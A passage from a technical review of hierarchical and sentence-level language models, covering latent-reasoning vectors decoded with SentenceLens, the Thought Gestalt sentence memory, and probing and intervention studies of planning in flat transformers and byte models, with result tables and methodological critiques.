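The decoder exactly reproduced 98.5 to 100 per cent of unseen steps from their semantic vectors. The researchers tested the contextual vectors by having the encoder and decoder solve whole problems, adding each new step to the text and encoding everything again. They solved 42.0 per cent of GSM8K problems and 89.9 per cent of Blocksworld problems, compared with 43.4 and 84.3 per cent for a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning as ordinary text (chain-of-thought). On these tasks, a single vector can evidently hold enough information to write the next step about as well as a flat model that attends to every earlier token.

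### The latent model

The global model, which the paper calls a latent model, is another copy of GPT-2. It takes the question's tokens and the vectors for earlier steps, and outputs a vector for the next step:

$$\hat v_{t+1}=G(q,v_1,\dots,v_t).$$

The encoder and decoder are frozen, and the latent model learns mainly from the decoder's error on the next step's tokens. Hwang and colleagues chose this loss to avoid the averaging that comes with squared error. SONAR-LLM, published three months later, uses the same kind of loss. In Hwang and colleagues' model, a contrastive loss also pulls $\hat v_{t+1}$ towards the encoder's vector for that step.

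The system can generate in two ways. In discretized mode, the decoder turns each predicted vector into text, and the encoder turns that text into a new vector, which is the latent model's next input. In continuous mode, the predicted vector is itself the next input, and only the answer has to be decoded into text. A typical Blocksworld solution has nine steps of eight tokens, so continuous mode needs about nine vectors, compared with about 73 tokens for written reasoning.

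The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first in discretized mode and then in continuous mode. Coconut, an earlier method, feeds a flat model's last hidden state back in as its next input instead of a word.

| Method | ProsQA | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
| Written chain-of-thought | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
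| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| Semantic | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
| Contextual | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Contextual-contrastive | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Semantic input, contextual output | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |

The contextual versions roughly matched written reasoning on CommonsenseQA, beat it on ProsQA and did somewhat worse on the other two. Differences of a few points mean little, because the researchers reported each model's best test score across its saved versions, and the Blocksworld test had only 380 problems.

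In continuous mode, the contextual-contrastive model needed 31 to 62 per cent fewer operations than written reasoning, an average reduction of almost half. On Blocksworld, it needed 28.6 billion operations per problem, compared with 58.7 billion for written reasoning. The reduction was smallest on ProsQA, where both methods have to process questions that average 357 tokens.

It is unclear how well the method scales. On CommonsenseQA, it performed about as well as written reasoning in GPT-2 versions with 345 and 775 million parameters. But the researchers found larger models more sensitive to training settings, which often widened the gap with written reasoning.

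### Is this a test of compression against prediction?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that contextual vectors consistently outperform semantic ones. Contextual vectors were clearly better on CommonsenseQA and Blocksworld, and on Blocksworld the semantic version was worse than answering without any steps. But the two were about equal on GSM8K in discretized mode, and the semantic version beat the contextual-contrastive one on ProsQA.

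These results bear only indirectly on whether a global state should compress or predict, because no latent model was trained only to compress. All the latent models in the table have a predictive loss, and they differ in the encoder that supplies their inputs and the decoder that turns their outputs into text.

The version with semantic inputs and contextual outputs helps separate the effects of inputs and outputs. In discretized mode, changing only the outputs from semantic to contextual raised the Blocksworld score from 32.9 to 67.1 and the CommonsenseQA score from 28.5 to 34.9. The fully contextual version scored 70.0 and 35.2. Most of the advantage on these two tasks therefore came from the outputs, and plain records of earlier steps worked well as inputs. In continuous mode this version did worse, perhaps because it feeds contextual vectors into a model trained on semantic ones.

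The output side matters possibly because a semantic decoder, like SONAR's, learns to write one particular sentence from each vector, while a contextual decoder learns to assign probabilities to the possible next steps. Those probabilities could help in Blocksworld, where two moves can sometimes come in either order. The training data also differed on CommonsenseQA. The semantic encoder and decoder learned from general web text, because the task had too few examples, while the contextual ones learned from the task.

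In continuous mode, the contrastive version, which pulls contextual vectors towards semantic ones, raised the Blocksworld score from 70.5 to 80.8 but lowered the ProsQA score from 92.6 to 81.6. The paper suggests that keeping several possibilities open helps on ProsQA, and that a single target sentence discourages this.

More recent work suggests that the trouble with semantic vectors may be their precision, since the model has to generate every detail they preserve. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) compresses a whole chain of reasoning into a few vectors and trains a model to generate them from the question, using a method related to diffusion. Across 66 versions of the compression network, more accurate reconstruction did not go with more correct solutions (correlation −0.12). Using 32 vectors instead of eight raised exact reconstruction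 from 96.8 to 99.4 per cent but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 47.1 to 25.4 per cent.

Their best version still learned its vectors by reconstruction, but training added noise and other corruption so that slightly wrong vectors would decode correctly. With a one-billion-parameter Llama, it solved 59.1 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 62.5 per cent for written reasoning. Reconstruction can thus produce useful vectors if small errors in them don't change the decoded text. Hwang and colleagues don't describe corrupting their semantic vectors in this way.

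### Reading a trace with SentenceLens

Hwang and colleagues also built SentenceLens, a tool that passes the latent model's hidden states through the sentence decoder. Decoding the last layer gives the sentence for each predicted step, and decoding earlier layers is meant to show how that step forms.

The main published trace comes from the 775-million-parameter GPT-2 with contextual-contrastive vectors in continuous mode. The question is why a hungry person would go fishing, and the answer options are to see the fish, to have fun, catching fish, wet clothes and killing. The table contains paraphrases of the decoded sentences.

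| Step | Selected earlier layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eating a lot raises energy levels (layer 19). Hungry people try to relieve their hunger (22). | A hungry person is probably doing something that requires food. |
| 2 | A hungry person is likely to eat (9). Catching fish is physical activity (20). | Fishing is common among people who enjoy the outdoors. |
| 3 | Fishing is common among people who enjoy catching fish (4). Catching fish can be enjoyable (21). | People go fishing for fun. |
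| 4 | Catching fish is a direct source of food (9 and 21). | Fishing is a common recreation. |
| 5 | People often fish with friends (5). | The answer is C, catching fish. |

The last-layer sentences for steps 2 to 4 describe fishing as a pastime, which would support "have fun" better than the answer the model gave. The best support for that answer is the sentence about food, which appears only at earlier layers of step 4. Those layers could still have influenced the answer, since later positions in a transformer can attend to them. But the trace doesn't show whether they did, or whether the model took the answer directly from the question.

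The trace also shows only nine of about 175 readings from earlier layers, since the model has 36 layers and the trace covers five steps. The decoder, which learned only from finished vectors, may supply some of the content, as in Pochinkov and colleagues' experiments. In a second trace, about men's hair loss, the sentence at layer 19 states that the human body needs energy. This has little to do with hair, but resembles the sentence about energy at layer 19 of the fishing trace. Decoding random or average vectors would show how often such sentences come from the decoder alone.

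In a third trace, the question is why someone would take a bus to work, and a sentence about commuting appears before the first step is complete. The paper treats this as the correct answer, "commute", appearing early. But "bus" and "work" are both in the question, so a decoder could produce the sentence from a state that encoded only those two words.

GPT-4o rated the decoded chains as less sound than written chain-of-thought, even though the two methods reached similar accuracy on CommonsenseQA. So some correct answers may not depend on the decoded steps.

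### Did the model use the decoded sentence?

The paper does not show that the model used its earlier steps to reach the answer. The researchers never changed the content of a vector to see whether the answer changed to match. They did add random noise to the vectors, which lowered accuracy, especially on GSM8K. The vectors therefore matter, but noise in the vector for the final answer could lower accuracy even if the model ignored every earlier step.

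Ouali and colleagues tested whether a model's answer follows the vectors it generates, a test that SentenceLens lacks. In one example, Ann is nine, her brother is twice her age, and the question asks how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, but it would be 19 if Ann were eight. The researchers took the vectors the model had generated for the version where Ann is eight, inserted them while it answered the original, and checked whether it answered 19. Across 824 such pairs, their final model's answer followed the inserted vectors 37 per cent of the time. Among pairs where the model could solve both problems unaided, the figure was 76 per cent.

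They applied the same test to Coconut. Where the edit changed an intermediate value, they could read the new value from Coconut's vectors in 45 per cent of pairs, but the answer was consistent with it in only 9 per cent.

Other studies of Coconut reached similar conclusions. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors has little effect on its reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped the reasoning early and found that Coconut rarely needed any of its vectors on ProsQA. When they trained one model to answer both with and without the vectors, it did equally well either way, so the benefit probably came from training on reasoning steps. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that Coconut-style models became less responsive to changed facts in ProsQA problems once training had replaced all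 the written steps with vectors.

The latent model of Hwang and colleagues works differently from Coconut, and its vectors have to support a readable step. But like Coconut, it has direct access to the question, so its high ProsQA scores don't show that it uses the vectors for earlier steps. Stopping the model early would be a simple way to check. Intervening would be even easier in discretized mode, because the decoded sentence goes back into the system as text. A researcher could change the 9 in the ducks problem to an 8 and see whether the answer became 16.

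### Short steps with few alternatives

The next sentence in these datasets is far more predictable than in open prose. Steps in the test problems average 6.1 tokens on GSM8K and 10.8 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 27 for sentences in the LCM's training data. Outside CommonsenseQA, most steps follow a fixed pattern, such as "Every scrompus is a rempus", and the question supplies most of the words that can fill it. A vector only has to specify a multiplication and its numbers to predict the second step of the ducks problem, whereas the next sentence of a story might introduce a new character or event.

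The way the steps are written also affects how well vectors can encode them. Ouali and colleagues found that eight vectors could exactly reproduce 98.5 per cent of reasoning chains written as equations, but only 43.8 per cent of the same chains written in ordinary sentences.

The good scores are therefore evidence of forward content mainly where the earlier text leaves few choices. They are not evidence of commitment, because the latent model is deterministic, so in continuous mode the question fixes the whole series of step vectors. The system has some reach, since the latent model computes several of these vectors before the decoder writes the answer. But the output contains only a short answer, not the steps the vectors represent, so SentenceLens offers a possible reading of those steps.

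## The sentence memory of Thought Gestalt

Thought Gestalt (TG), described in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025), writes a sentence token by token. Only then does it compress the sentence into one vector, which it stores for use in writing later sentences. The other sentence-level models predict a vector for the next sentence or reasoning step.

The name comes from the Sentence Gestalt model, which McClelland and Mark St. John published in 1990. That small recurrent network processed a sentence word by word and built a single vector for the event, from which one could decode who did what to whom. LibreTexts' textbook page *Syntax and Semantics in a Sentence Gestalt* presents the model as an alternative to theories in which the brain attaches words to roles afresh for every sentence. TG also borrows from research on reading, which shows that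 people soon forget the exact wording of a text but remember what happened in it. TG likewise keeps exact words only for the current sentence.

### Writing a sentence and storing it

The main version has twelve layers and about 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings, like the smallest GPT-2. In half of the layers, the tokens of the current sentence attend to one another, and in the other half they attend to a memory of up to 40 sentence vectors. Sentences average about 25 tokens, so a full memory covers roughly 1,000 tokens, the length of GPT-2's context. A separate program splits the text into sentences beforehand, divides any longer than 64 tokens, and marks where each begins and ends.

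The vector for sentence $j$ comes from the state at its end marker in layer 7, multiplied by a learned matrix $W$. Later sentences depend on earlier ones only through these vectors:

$$m_j=W\,h^{(7)}_{j,\text{end}},\qquad p(\text{sentence }j)=\prod_k p\big(x_{j,k}\,\big|\,m_{j-40},\dots,m_{j-1},\,x_{j,1},\dots,x_{j,k-1}\big).$$

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland chose a middle layer because the top layers of a transformer tend to specialise in predicting the next token. By layer 7 the network has read from the memory several times, so $m_j$ can also contain information about earlier sentences. The model also uses $m_j$ in place of the next sentence's start marker, which gives the first word some context.

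TG has no separate global model, since the same weights generate both the words and the sentence vectors. It also has no bypass. Suppose a story begins "The old dog slept while the rain fell on the tin roof. At noon the rain stopped." When TG generates the third sentence, it has a vector for each of the first two but none of their words. If it starts with "He", any information about the dog has to come from the vectors.

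### How later sentences train earlier vectors

The only loss is the usual one on tokens, with no separate target for the stored vectors. During training, the program keeps a record of the calculations behind each stored vector, so if the model predicts the third sentence badly, the error signal travels back through the attention to $m_1$ and into the weights that produced it. Training adjusts those weights so that vectors for similar sentences keep more of the details, such as the dog, that help the model predict later text.

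With $\mathcal L_t$ for the loss on sentence $t$ and $\mathcal L$ for the total, the signal that reaches $m_j$ is

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dm_j}=\sum_{t=j+1}^{j+40}\frac{\partial\mathcal L_t}{\partial m_j}+\sum_{i=j+1}^{j+40}\left(\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial m_j}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{d\mathcal L}{dm_i}.$$

The first sum covers the 40 sentences that use $m_j$ directly. The second covers the vectors that the model computed using $m_j$, which can carry the signal back from even later sentences. To keep this chain manageable, the researchers cut the training documents into streams and cleared the memory between them. The limit on stream length started at 30 sentences and rose by 12 after every five passes through the data, which extended the chain from about 750 tokens to about 2,000.

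This makes a TG vector useful over a much longer span of text than the final state of a Block Transformer, which is used only for the next block. A vector that stores information about the dog carries some information about later text, because characters tend to reappear, but it need not indicate what the dog will do. It also can't settle a choice that the text leaves open, because TG computes it without random sampling.

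### Small gains on a small corpus

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland trained TG and GPT-2 from scratch on parts of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The largest part had 50 million tokens. Ho and colleagues used 6,000 times as many to train the Block Transformer. The table gives test perplexity for both models and for several variants, all with about 85 million parameters.

| Model | 20 million tokens | 30 million | 50 million |
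|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2 with sentence markers | 36.6 | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| TG | 37.1 | 29.8 | 23.2 |
| TG with 25-token spans | 38.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| TG with 50-token spans | 38.4 | 31.6 | 24.5 |
| TG with 75-token spans | 37.8 | 31.5 | 24.2 |
| TG, gradients cut at the memory | – | 35.0 | – |
| GPT-2 with a gist mask | 48.3 | 40.6 | 31.9 |

TG's lead over plain GPT-2 is 2 to 4 per cent. The researchers estimate from fitted curves that GPT-2 would need either 5 to 8 per cent more training text or 33 to 42 per cent more parameters to catch up. The parameter estimate comes from models with at most 21 million parameters, and the lead may not last as models grow. With 50 million training tokens, TG's perplexity was 13 per cent lower than GPT-2's at 1.3 million parameters, 7 per cent lower at 21 million and 3 per cent lower at 85 million.

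A lead this small could also have other causes. In training, TG randomly blanks out 15 per cent of the words in a sentence so that the network relies more on its memory. This can also reduce overfitting when a model passes over a small corpus many times, and Borazjanizadeh and McClelland describe it only for TG. They report training speeds for TG's variants but not for GPT-2. A flat model can train on all the tokens of a text in parallel, while TG must finish one sentence before it starts the next. They acknowledge that their experiments are far below industrial scale.

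### Sentences against arbitrary spans

To isolate the effect of sentence boundaries, the researchers kept TG's architecture and training but cut the text every 25, 50 or 75 tokens. All three versions did worse than TG at every data size, and worse than plain GPT-2 at 50 million tokens. They conclude that it is better to compress coherent units than arbitrary ones.

Some of the difference may come from the boundary markers. The program that places them processes finished documents, so a marker can reveal something about the text after it, and the reported perplexities exclude the loss on the markers themselves. Adding the same markers to GPT-2 lowered its perplexity by 1.5 at 20 million tokens, enough to beat TG. TG's advantage over 25-token spans at that size was 1.8, so the markers could account for most of it if they help TG as much as they help GPT-2. At 50 million tokens, the markers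 lowered GPT-2's perplexity by only 0.3, while TG's advantage over the spans was 1.5, so the boundaries seem to help beyond what the markers reveal about later text. GPT-2 with markers is also the fairer baseline for TG at this size, and TG's perplexity is about 2 per cent lower (23.2 against 23.7).

The experiment does not show why sentences work better. A 25-token span might end with "the mayor of New", leaving the model to predict "York" from vectors alone. At the end of a sentence, the next word usually depends less on the exact words before it. Sentence boundaries may therefore be good places to discard the wording, whether or not each sentence is a natural unit of meaning. The steady improvement from 25 to 75 tokens fits this explanation, because longer spans interrupt fewer phrases. Researchers could test it by letting each span attend to the last five tokens of the previous one. If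 arbitrary spans then did as well as sentences, the interrupted phrases would explain the result.

### Compression by masking

Changing the attention mask of an ordinary transformer is a simpler way to get the same pattern of access. In the gist-mask version of GPT-2, tokens attend to their own sentence and only to the end markers of earlier sentences, so the markers have to serve as summaries, or gists. Perplexity rose to 31.9, even though the markers sit at sentence boundaries and receive training signals from later text.

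A masked transformer differs from TG mainly in when the summary becomes available. Each of its layers reads the end markers as they stand at that depth, and in the first layer an end marker contains nothing about its sentence yet. TG finishes a sentence's vector before the next sentence begins, so even its lowest memory layer reads a complete summary. Another ablation supports this explanation. Placing TG's finished vectors in front of the sentence as if they were tokens, instead of in a separate memory, gave a perplexity of 30.2 at 30 million tokens, close to TG's 29.8 and far from the gist mask's 40.6.

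In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025) found that masking can do better in a large pretrained model, a three-billion-parameter Llama. They added one to eight gist tokens after each sentence and fine-tuned the model on about four billion tokens. Its HellaSwag score fell from 70.9 to 63.6 with one gist token and to 67.9 with eight. Recall of details from long texts depended far more on the number of gist tokens. The original model scored 100 on this test, and the compressed versions scored 1 with one gist token, 30 with two, 90 with four and 95 with eight.

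A memory with one vector per sentence may therefore support ordinary prediction fairly well but still lose exact names and numbers. TG stores even less than a gist token does, because all its layers share one vector, while a gist token leaves a separate key and value at every layer. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland did not test recall over long texts. Vector size need not be the obstacle, since Tarasov and colleagues cite an experiment that packed up to 1,568 tokens into one vector for an eight-billion-parameter model. However, that experiment optimised the vector for the particular text, which is easier than writing it in a single pass.

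### Cutting the signal from later text

Of the changes to TG itself, cutting the gradients at the memory had the largest effect. Later sentences could still read the stored vectors, but errors in predicting those sentences no longer changed the weights that had produced the vectors. Perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0, worse than plain GPT-2's 30.9. Most other changes, such as taking the vector from the last layer or using an ordinary start marker, raised perplexity by 0.4 to 0.7. The researchers conclude that a memory alone is not enough and that later text has to train it.

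Wu and colleagues made a similar cut between every pair of positions in a flat model of GPT-2's size. Its loss rose by 0.12, from 3.28 to 3.40. On the same logarithmic scale, TG's loss rose by 0.16, although tokens within a sentence could still train one another. The comparison is rough because the texts and training differed, but it suggests that a single vector per sentence depends somewhat more on training from later text than a flat model's many token states do.

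The two experiments also differ in what training signal remained after the gradients were cut. In the flat model, every position still had a next token to predict, so its state was still trained. In TG, no word follows the end marker within the sentence, and the matrix $W$ affects only the stored vectors. With the gradients cut, $W$ apparently stayed at its random starting values. The ablation thus compares vectors trained to help with later sentences with vectors that had almost no training as summaries. One could separate the two effects by training each vector to reproduce its own sentence while still blocking the signal from later ones. If that version also fell well short of TG, it would show that training on later sentences shapes the vectors in ways that learning to compress a sentence does not.

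### The father–son test

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland argue that TG represents relations better than a flat model. They tested this with prompts such as "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is", where the right answer is Michael. The test adapts the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". In this test the fact is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember it from training.

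The test compared the probabilities of the two names over 1,000 prompts. On average, TG gave the wrong name roughly twelve times the probability of the right one after 12 million training tokens, and still about three times after 50 million. GPT-2's preference for the wrong name grew until 30 million tokens and then shrank only slightly. The released GPT-2, which was trained on far more text, also strongly preferred the wrong name.

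The improvement could come from weaker copying. A flat model can attend to the words "is John" and may repeat them after the next "is". TG has only a vector for that sentence, which makes exact repetition harder. The same limitation shows in prompts that repeat the original statement, where copying gives the right answer and GPT-2 was more confident than TG. Weaker copying doesn't fully explain the improvement, because TG's probability for the right name also rose in the reversed prompts. But a model could produce that rise by retrieving the names Michael and John from the earlier sentence and choosing the one that the question doesn't already contain, without representing who was whose father.

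A prompt with two families would rule out this shortcut. To complete "The son of Michael is John. The son of Peter is David. The father of John is", the model would have to connect John with Michael rather than Peter.

### Whether the vectors are thoughts

The paper reports no attempt to interpret the sentence vectors by probing them, decoding them into text, or altering one to see how later sentences change. The only internals it examines are the memory gates, learned numbers that scale how much each memory layer adds to the token states. The gates grew during training and were larger in deeper layers. This suggests that the model came to use its memory more, but does not show what information it used. How much it used the memory is also uncertain, because a layer with half the gate and twice the output weights would behave identically.

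Borazjanizadeh and McClelland describe each vector as capturing a sentence's "holistic meaning", beyond a sum of its tokens. Elsewhere they more cautiously treat sentence boundaries as a stand-in for the boundaries of thoughts, and sentence vectors as a first step towards models of whole situations. Better prediction does not justify the claim about holistic meaning, because a list of a sentence's names, topic and tense, which few people would call a thought, would also lower the loss on later text if the vector stored it.

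Some of the missing tests would be simple. A probe should be able to tell who bit whom from the vectors for "The dog bit Sam" and "Sam bit the dog", as with the 1990 model. GPT-2 with sentence markers would make a good comparison, since it has an end marker in the same place, vectors of the same size and nearly the same perplexity. Researchers could also swap the two vectors and check whether the story goes on to treat Sam or the dog as the one who is hurt. The result would be easy to interpret, because later sentences have access to the event only through the vector.

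## What models without a global level already do

Thought Gestalt and every other hierarchical design need to be compared with a flat model such as GPT-2, because information about upcoming text can't be attributed to the hierarchy if an equally good flat model also has it. Researchers have looked for such information more thoroughly in flat models than in two-level ones.

### Decoding the next paragraph

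Pochinkov and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 3B, using about a million texts the model had written. They took the model's state at a paragraph break and either inserted it into a blank copy of the model or mapped it to a SONAR vector like those the LCM predicts. The table compares the decoded text with the paragraph the model wrote. Similarity is the cosine between embeddings of the two texts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the two texts had subjects that were at least related, and whether they shared details with some supporting facts.

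| Source of the text | Similarity | Related subject (%) | Shared details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 4 | – |
| Blank context and first five tokens | 0.50 | – | 17 |
| Blank context and first ten tokens | – | 51 | – |
| State inserted into a copy | 0.43 | 43 | 15 |
| State mapped to a SONAR vector | 0.55 | 76 | 3 |
| Full earlier text, generated again | 0.82 | 99 | 79 |

By the similarity measure, a state predicts the coming paragraph about as well as the paragraph's first five tokens do, though those tokens can't necessarily be read from the state. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the SONAR method produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the other method produced a template with blanks for the year, place and field. The linear map gives one vector per state, so it may average over the possible paragraphs as Base-LCM does over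 sentences. That would explain why it recovers subjects much better than details.

The baselines leave out the most obvious comparison, a guess based on the topic of the earlier text. The copies that received five or ten real tokens had no other context, while the state comes from a model that had processed the whole document. If the document is about a poetry conference, a state that records only that topic will often match the next paragraph's subject. Using the previous paragraph's SONAR vector as the prediction would show how much of the score comes from the topic alone.

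The information also extends only a limited way ahead. The researchers trained another linear map to predict an outline of the whole answer from the state just after the prompt. The decoded outline had at least a related subject in 54 per cent of cases, but it matched even minimal details in only 24 per cent. Some of the subject matches probably came from the prompts, which gave a title and a vague list of topics.

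An experiment on Gemma 2 9B used 20 pairs of unrelated topics to test when information about the next paragraph appears. Text decoded from tokens before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity was 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. When an artificial break was inserted five tokens early, the similarity there was already 0.45, though the effect varied a lot between tokens. A flat model can apparently gather information about the next section when it reaches a boundary, much as a global model computes a new state at the end of a unit.

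A related experiment mixed the layers of two runs, one prompted to write a second paragraph on kidney disease and the other on monster trucks. The layers about 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the network most influenced which topic the model wrote about. But the prompt had already named the topic, so the model only had to retrieve an instruction.

### Planning a word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for planning. Under their stricter definition, a plan must shape the words before the planned one. To find the representations, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept.

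One task tests whether a model writes "an" before words such as "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Amplifying the features also worked in the models with four and eight billion parameters, which suggests they have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

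Smaller models also failed a similar test with numbers, writing "there are 1 dog". They had computed the right number, so the failure was in using it to choose the verb. The planned word in these tasks is only two words away. BLT's patches average about one word, so a global state in BLT that anticipated the next patch would do no more than a flat model already does.

The evidence for planning is weaker in rhyming couplets, which require it over a longer distance. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen turned down the features for the expected rhyme and turned up those for a rhyme from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The change also altered the words before the rhyme, but with the new rhyme's features still turned up, the models produced that rhyme about equally often after the altered words and after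 the original ones. So the models had a target sound but showed little sign of choosing earlier words to lead to it.

Another experiment looked for information about the whole next sentence. Researchers gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four animals the model would choose. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. The researchers then replaced that token's vectors at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and usually kept its original choice.

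Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model probably had not planned the animal. But it may have planned the animal and worked out its choice again after the swap, because a flat model can still attend to the rest of the original prompt. A strict two-level model cannot do this, so if its global state held the same information, replacing that state would change the animal much more often, even if the model planned no further ahead.

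### A rhyme that most models don't use

Ma and Rui swapped vectors between couplets with different rhymes in 14 models to distinguish information the models use from information that can merely be decoded from the vectors. The table shows how often the second line took the other couplet's rhyme when they replaced the vectors at a single position across all layers.

| Model | Last word of first line (%) | Line break (%) |
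|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

None of the ten models left out of the table exceeded 7 per cent at the line break. Yet in all four Gemma models and the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme clearly better than one at the next token. In the Qwen3 and Llama models with up to eight billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Decodable information at the line break is therefore common in large models but not nearly universal across models.

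Gemma-3-27B is the exception because it moves the rhyme information to the line break. When the researchers replaced one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the line break controlled it after that. Most of the effect came from five attention heads, which copy information between positions. Replacing only what these heads had carried from the last word changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the whole vector at the best layer. These rates are approximate because they come from only five pairs of couplets.

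In Gemma, the vector at the line break contains a sound copied from the first line, and that sound constrains a word about eight tokens later. But the first line had already determined the rhyme, so the copy is not evidence that the model committed to a choice that was still open.

A Block Transformer with a block boundary at the line break would have to do something similar, because information about the rhyme could reach the second line only through the context embedding. Intervening on that embedding should therefore succeed in any Block Transformer that rhymes well. Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, learned to use the line break even though it could have kept using the last word of the first line.

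### Grouping inside flat byte models

Flat models may also develop some of the grouping that hierarchical designs build in. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) trained transformers that process every byte at one level. A one-billion-parameter model was given phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" with the spaces removed, each followed by a copy. In the middle layers, attention from the copied bytes concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words. Several consecutive bytes attended to the same position, which suggests that it held a summary of the letters before it. Such a summary resembles the unit vector that an encoder passes to a global model, and it represents a word the model has already processed.

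To test whether the model could work with summaries alone, the researchers temporarily added a hierarchy to the trained network. A smaller byte model divided the prompt into groups averaging about four bytes, placing boundaries at hard-to-predict bytes. In a chosen range of layers, the network processed only the average vector of each group. The program then added the resulting changes back to the individual byte vectors. With layers 21 to 27 of 28 compressed this way, performance stayed close to normal on tests of knowledge, spelling and questions about images, without retraining.

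Several features of the experiment make the result less surprising:

- For the first 30 per cent of training, the model received averages of four byte vectors and predicted the next four bytes as an unordered group. The researchers had therefore already trained it on coarse units, so the grouping did not arise from byte prediction alone.
- The compression applied only to the prompt. The model still processed each byte of its answer separately, and the prompt's byte vectors bypassed the compressed layers.
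- A subword model did much worse under the same treatment, but four subword tokens cover about 18 bytes, so its groups contained far more text.

Late layers may also matter little at prompt positions. Skipping those seven layers entirely for the prompt would show how much the averaged vectors contributed.

Wang and colleagues also made the closest comparison in these papers between flat and two-level models. They measured the loss on each byte for their own flat model, BLT and H-Net, and found nearly the same distribution for all three. Between 56 and 59 per cent of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits, and about 7 to 8 per cent had a loss above 4 bits. The figures for the flat subword model were 16 and 2 per cent, but most of that difference disappeared when they averaged the byte losses over subword tokens. A global level therefore doesn't noticeably change how uncertainty is spread over bytes.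 However, the models were trained on different data, and a loss distribution doesn't show which states contain the information.

About 10 to 13 bytes of each 16-byte BLT draft were usable. In a drafting test by Wang and colleagues, a flat byte model with 200 million parameters chose the same byte as a billion-parameter model for an average of 9.5 bytes before the first disagreement. The two tests used different texts, and the flat model always received the correct preceding bytes, which makes the task easier. Still, a small model can predict a good deal of text without any global state, so BLT's long drafts are weak evidence of what its global states contain.

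### What grouping costs in fine detail

In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) compared flat and hierarchical byte models on CUTE, a test of tasks such as spelling a word or swapping two of its letters. They trained the models from scratch on the same text. In the hierarchical models, some layers ran only at word boundaries, and a residual connection carried the other byte vectors past those layers.

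The table gives results for 12-layer models after further training, either on CUTE examples alone or on general text with 1 per cent CUTE examples. The last column averages three general benchmarks.

| Model | CUTE training only | Mixed training | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, bytes | 94.0 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Six middle layers on words | 37.8 | 15.1 | 38.9 |
| Ten middle layers on words | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.8 |
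| Ten, with attention over bytes | 64.0 | 23.9 | 39.7 |
| Ten, with feedforward over bytes | 1.4 | 3.8 | 39.2 |
| Flat, subwords | 35.5 | 23.1 | 42.4 |

The fourth and fifth rows show results for the two parts of a transformer layer separately. Restoring byte-level attention in the ten middle layers recovered much of the lost ability, while restoring byte-level feedforward processing recovered almost none. To swap two letters, a model has to find them and move them to new positions, and attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions.

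The letters therefore probably remained in the byte vectors, but the model with ten word-level layers had only two layers in which attention could work on them. Results from 24-layer models support this explanation. A hierarchical version with 18 word-level middle layers could learn to manipulate letters, but learned it less well alongside general text. After training on CUTE alone, it scored 91.6, close to the flat model's 97.5. After mixed training, it scored 26.4, compared with the flat model's 55.8.

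In a strict design, the same details would have to pass through the global state. Omitting spelling from that state doesn't give it any information about coming text, though it may make the state look more abstract. The hierarchical models also did no better on the general benchmarks. They needed much less computation, however, and the 12-layer model with ten word-level layers trained 2.2 times as fast as the flat one. Edman and Fraser did not test how much a larger hierarchical model would gain from that saving.

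### The missing comparison

None of these five papers runs the same probe or intervention on a flat model and a two-level model with equal loss. The Block Transformer would be a good candidate for such a comparison, because a version with about a billion parameters should roughly match the training loss of Ho and colleagues' flat model with 302 million.

Researchers could pause both models at the same paragraph breaks and train the same kind of linear map to predict SONAR vectors. The map's input would be the context embedding in the hierarchical model and each layer in turn in the flat model. The input vectors would be the same size, and the previous paragraph would serve as a baseline.

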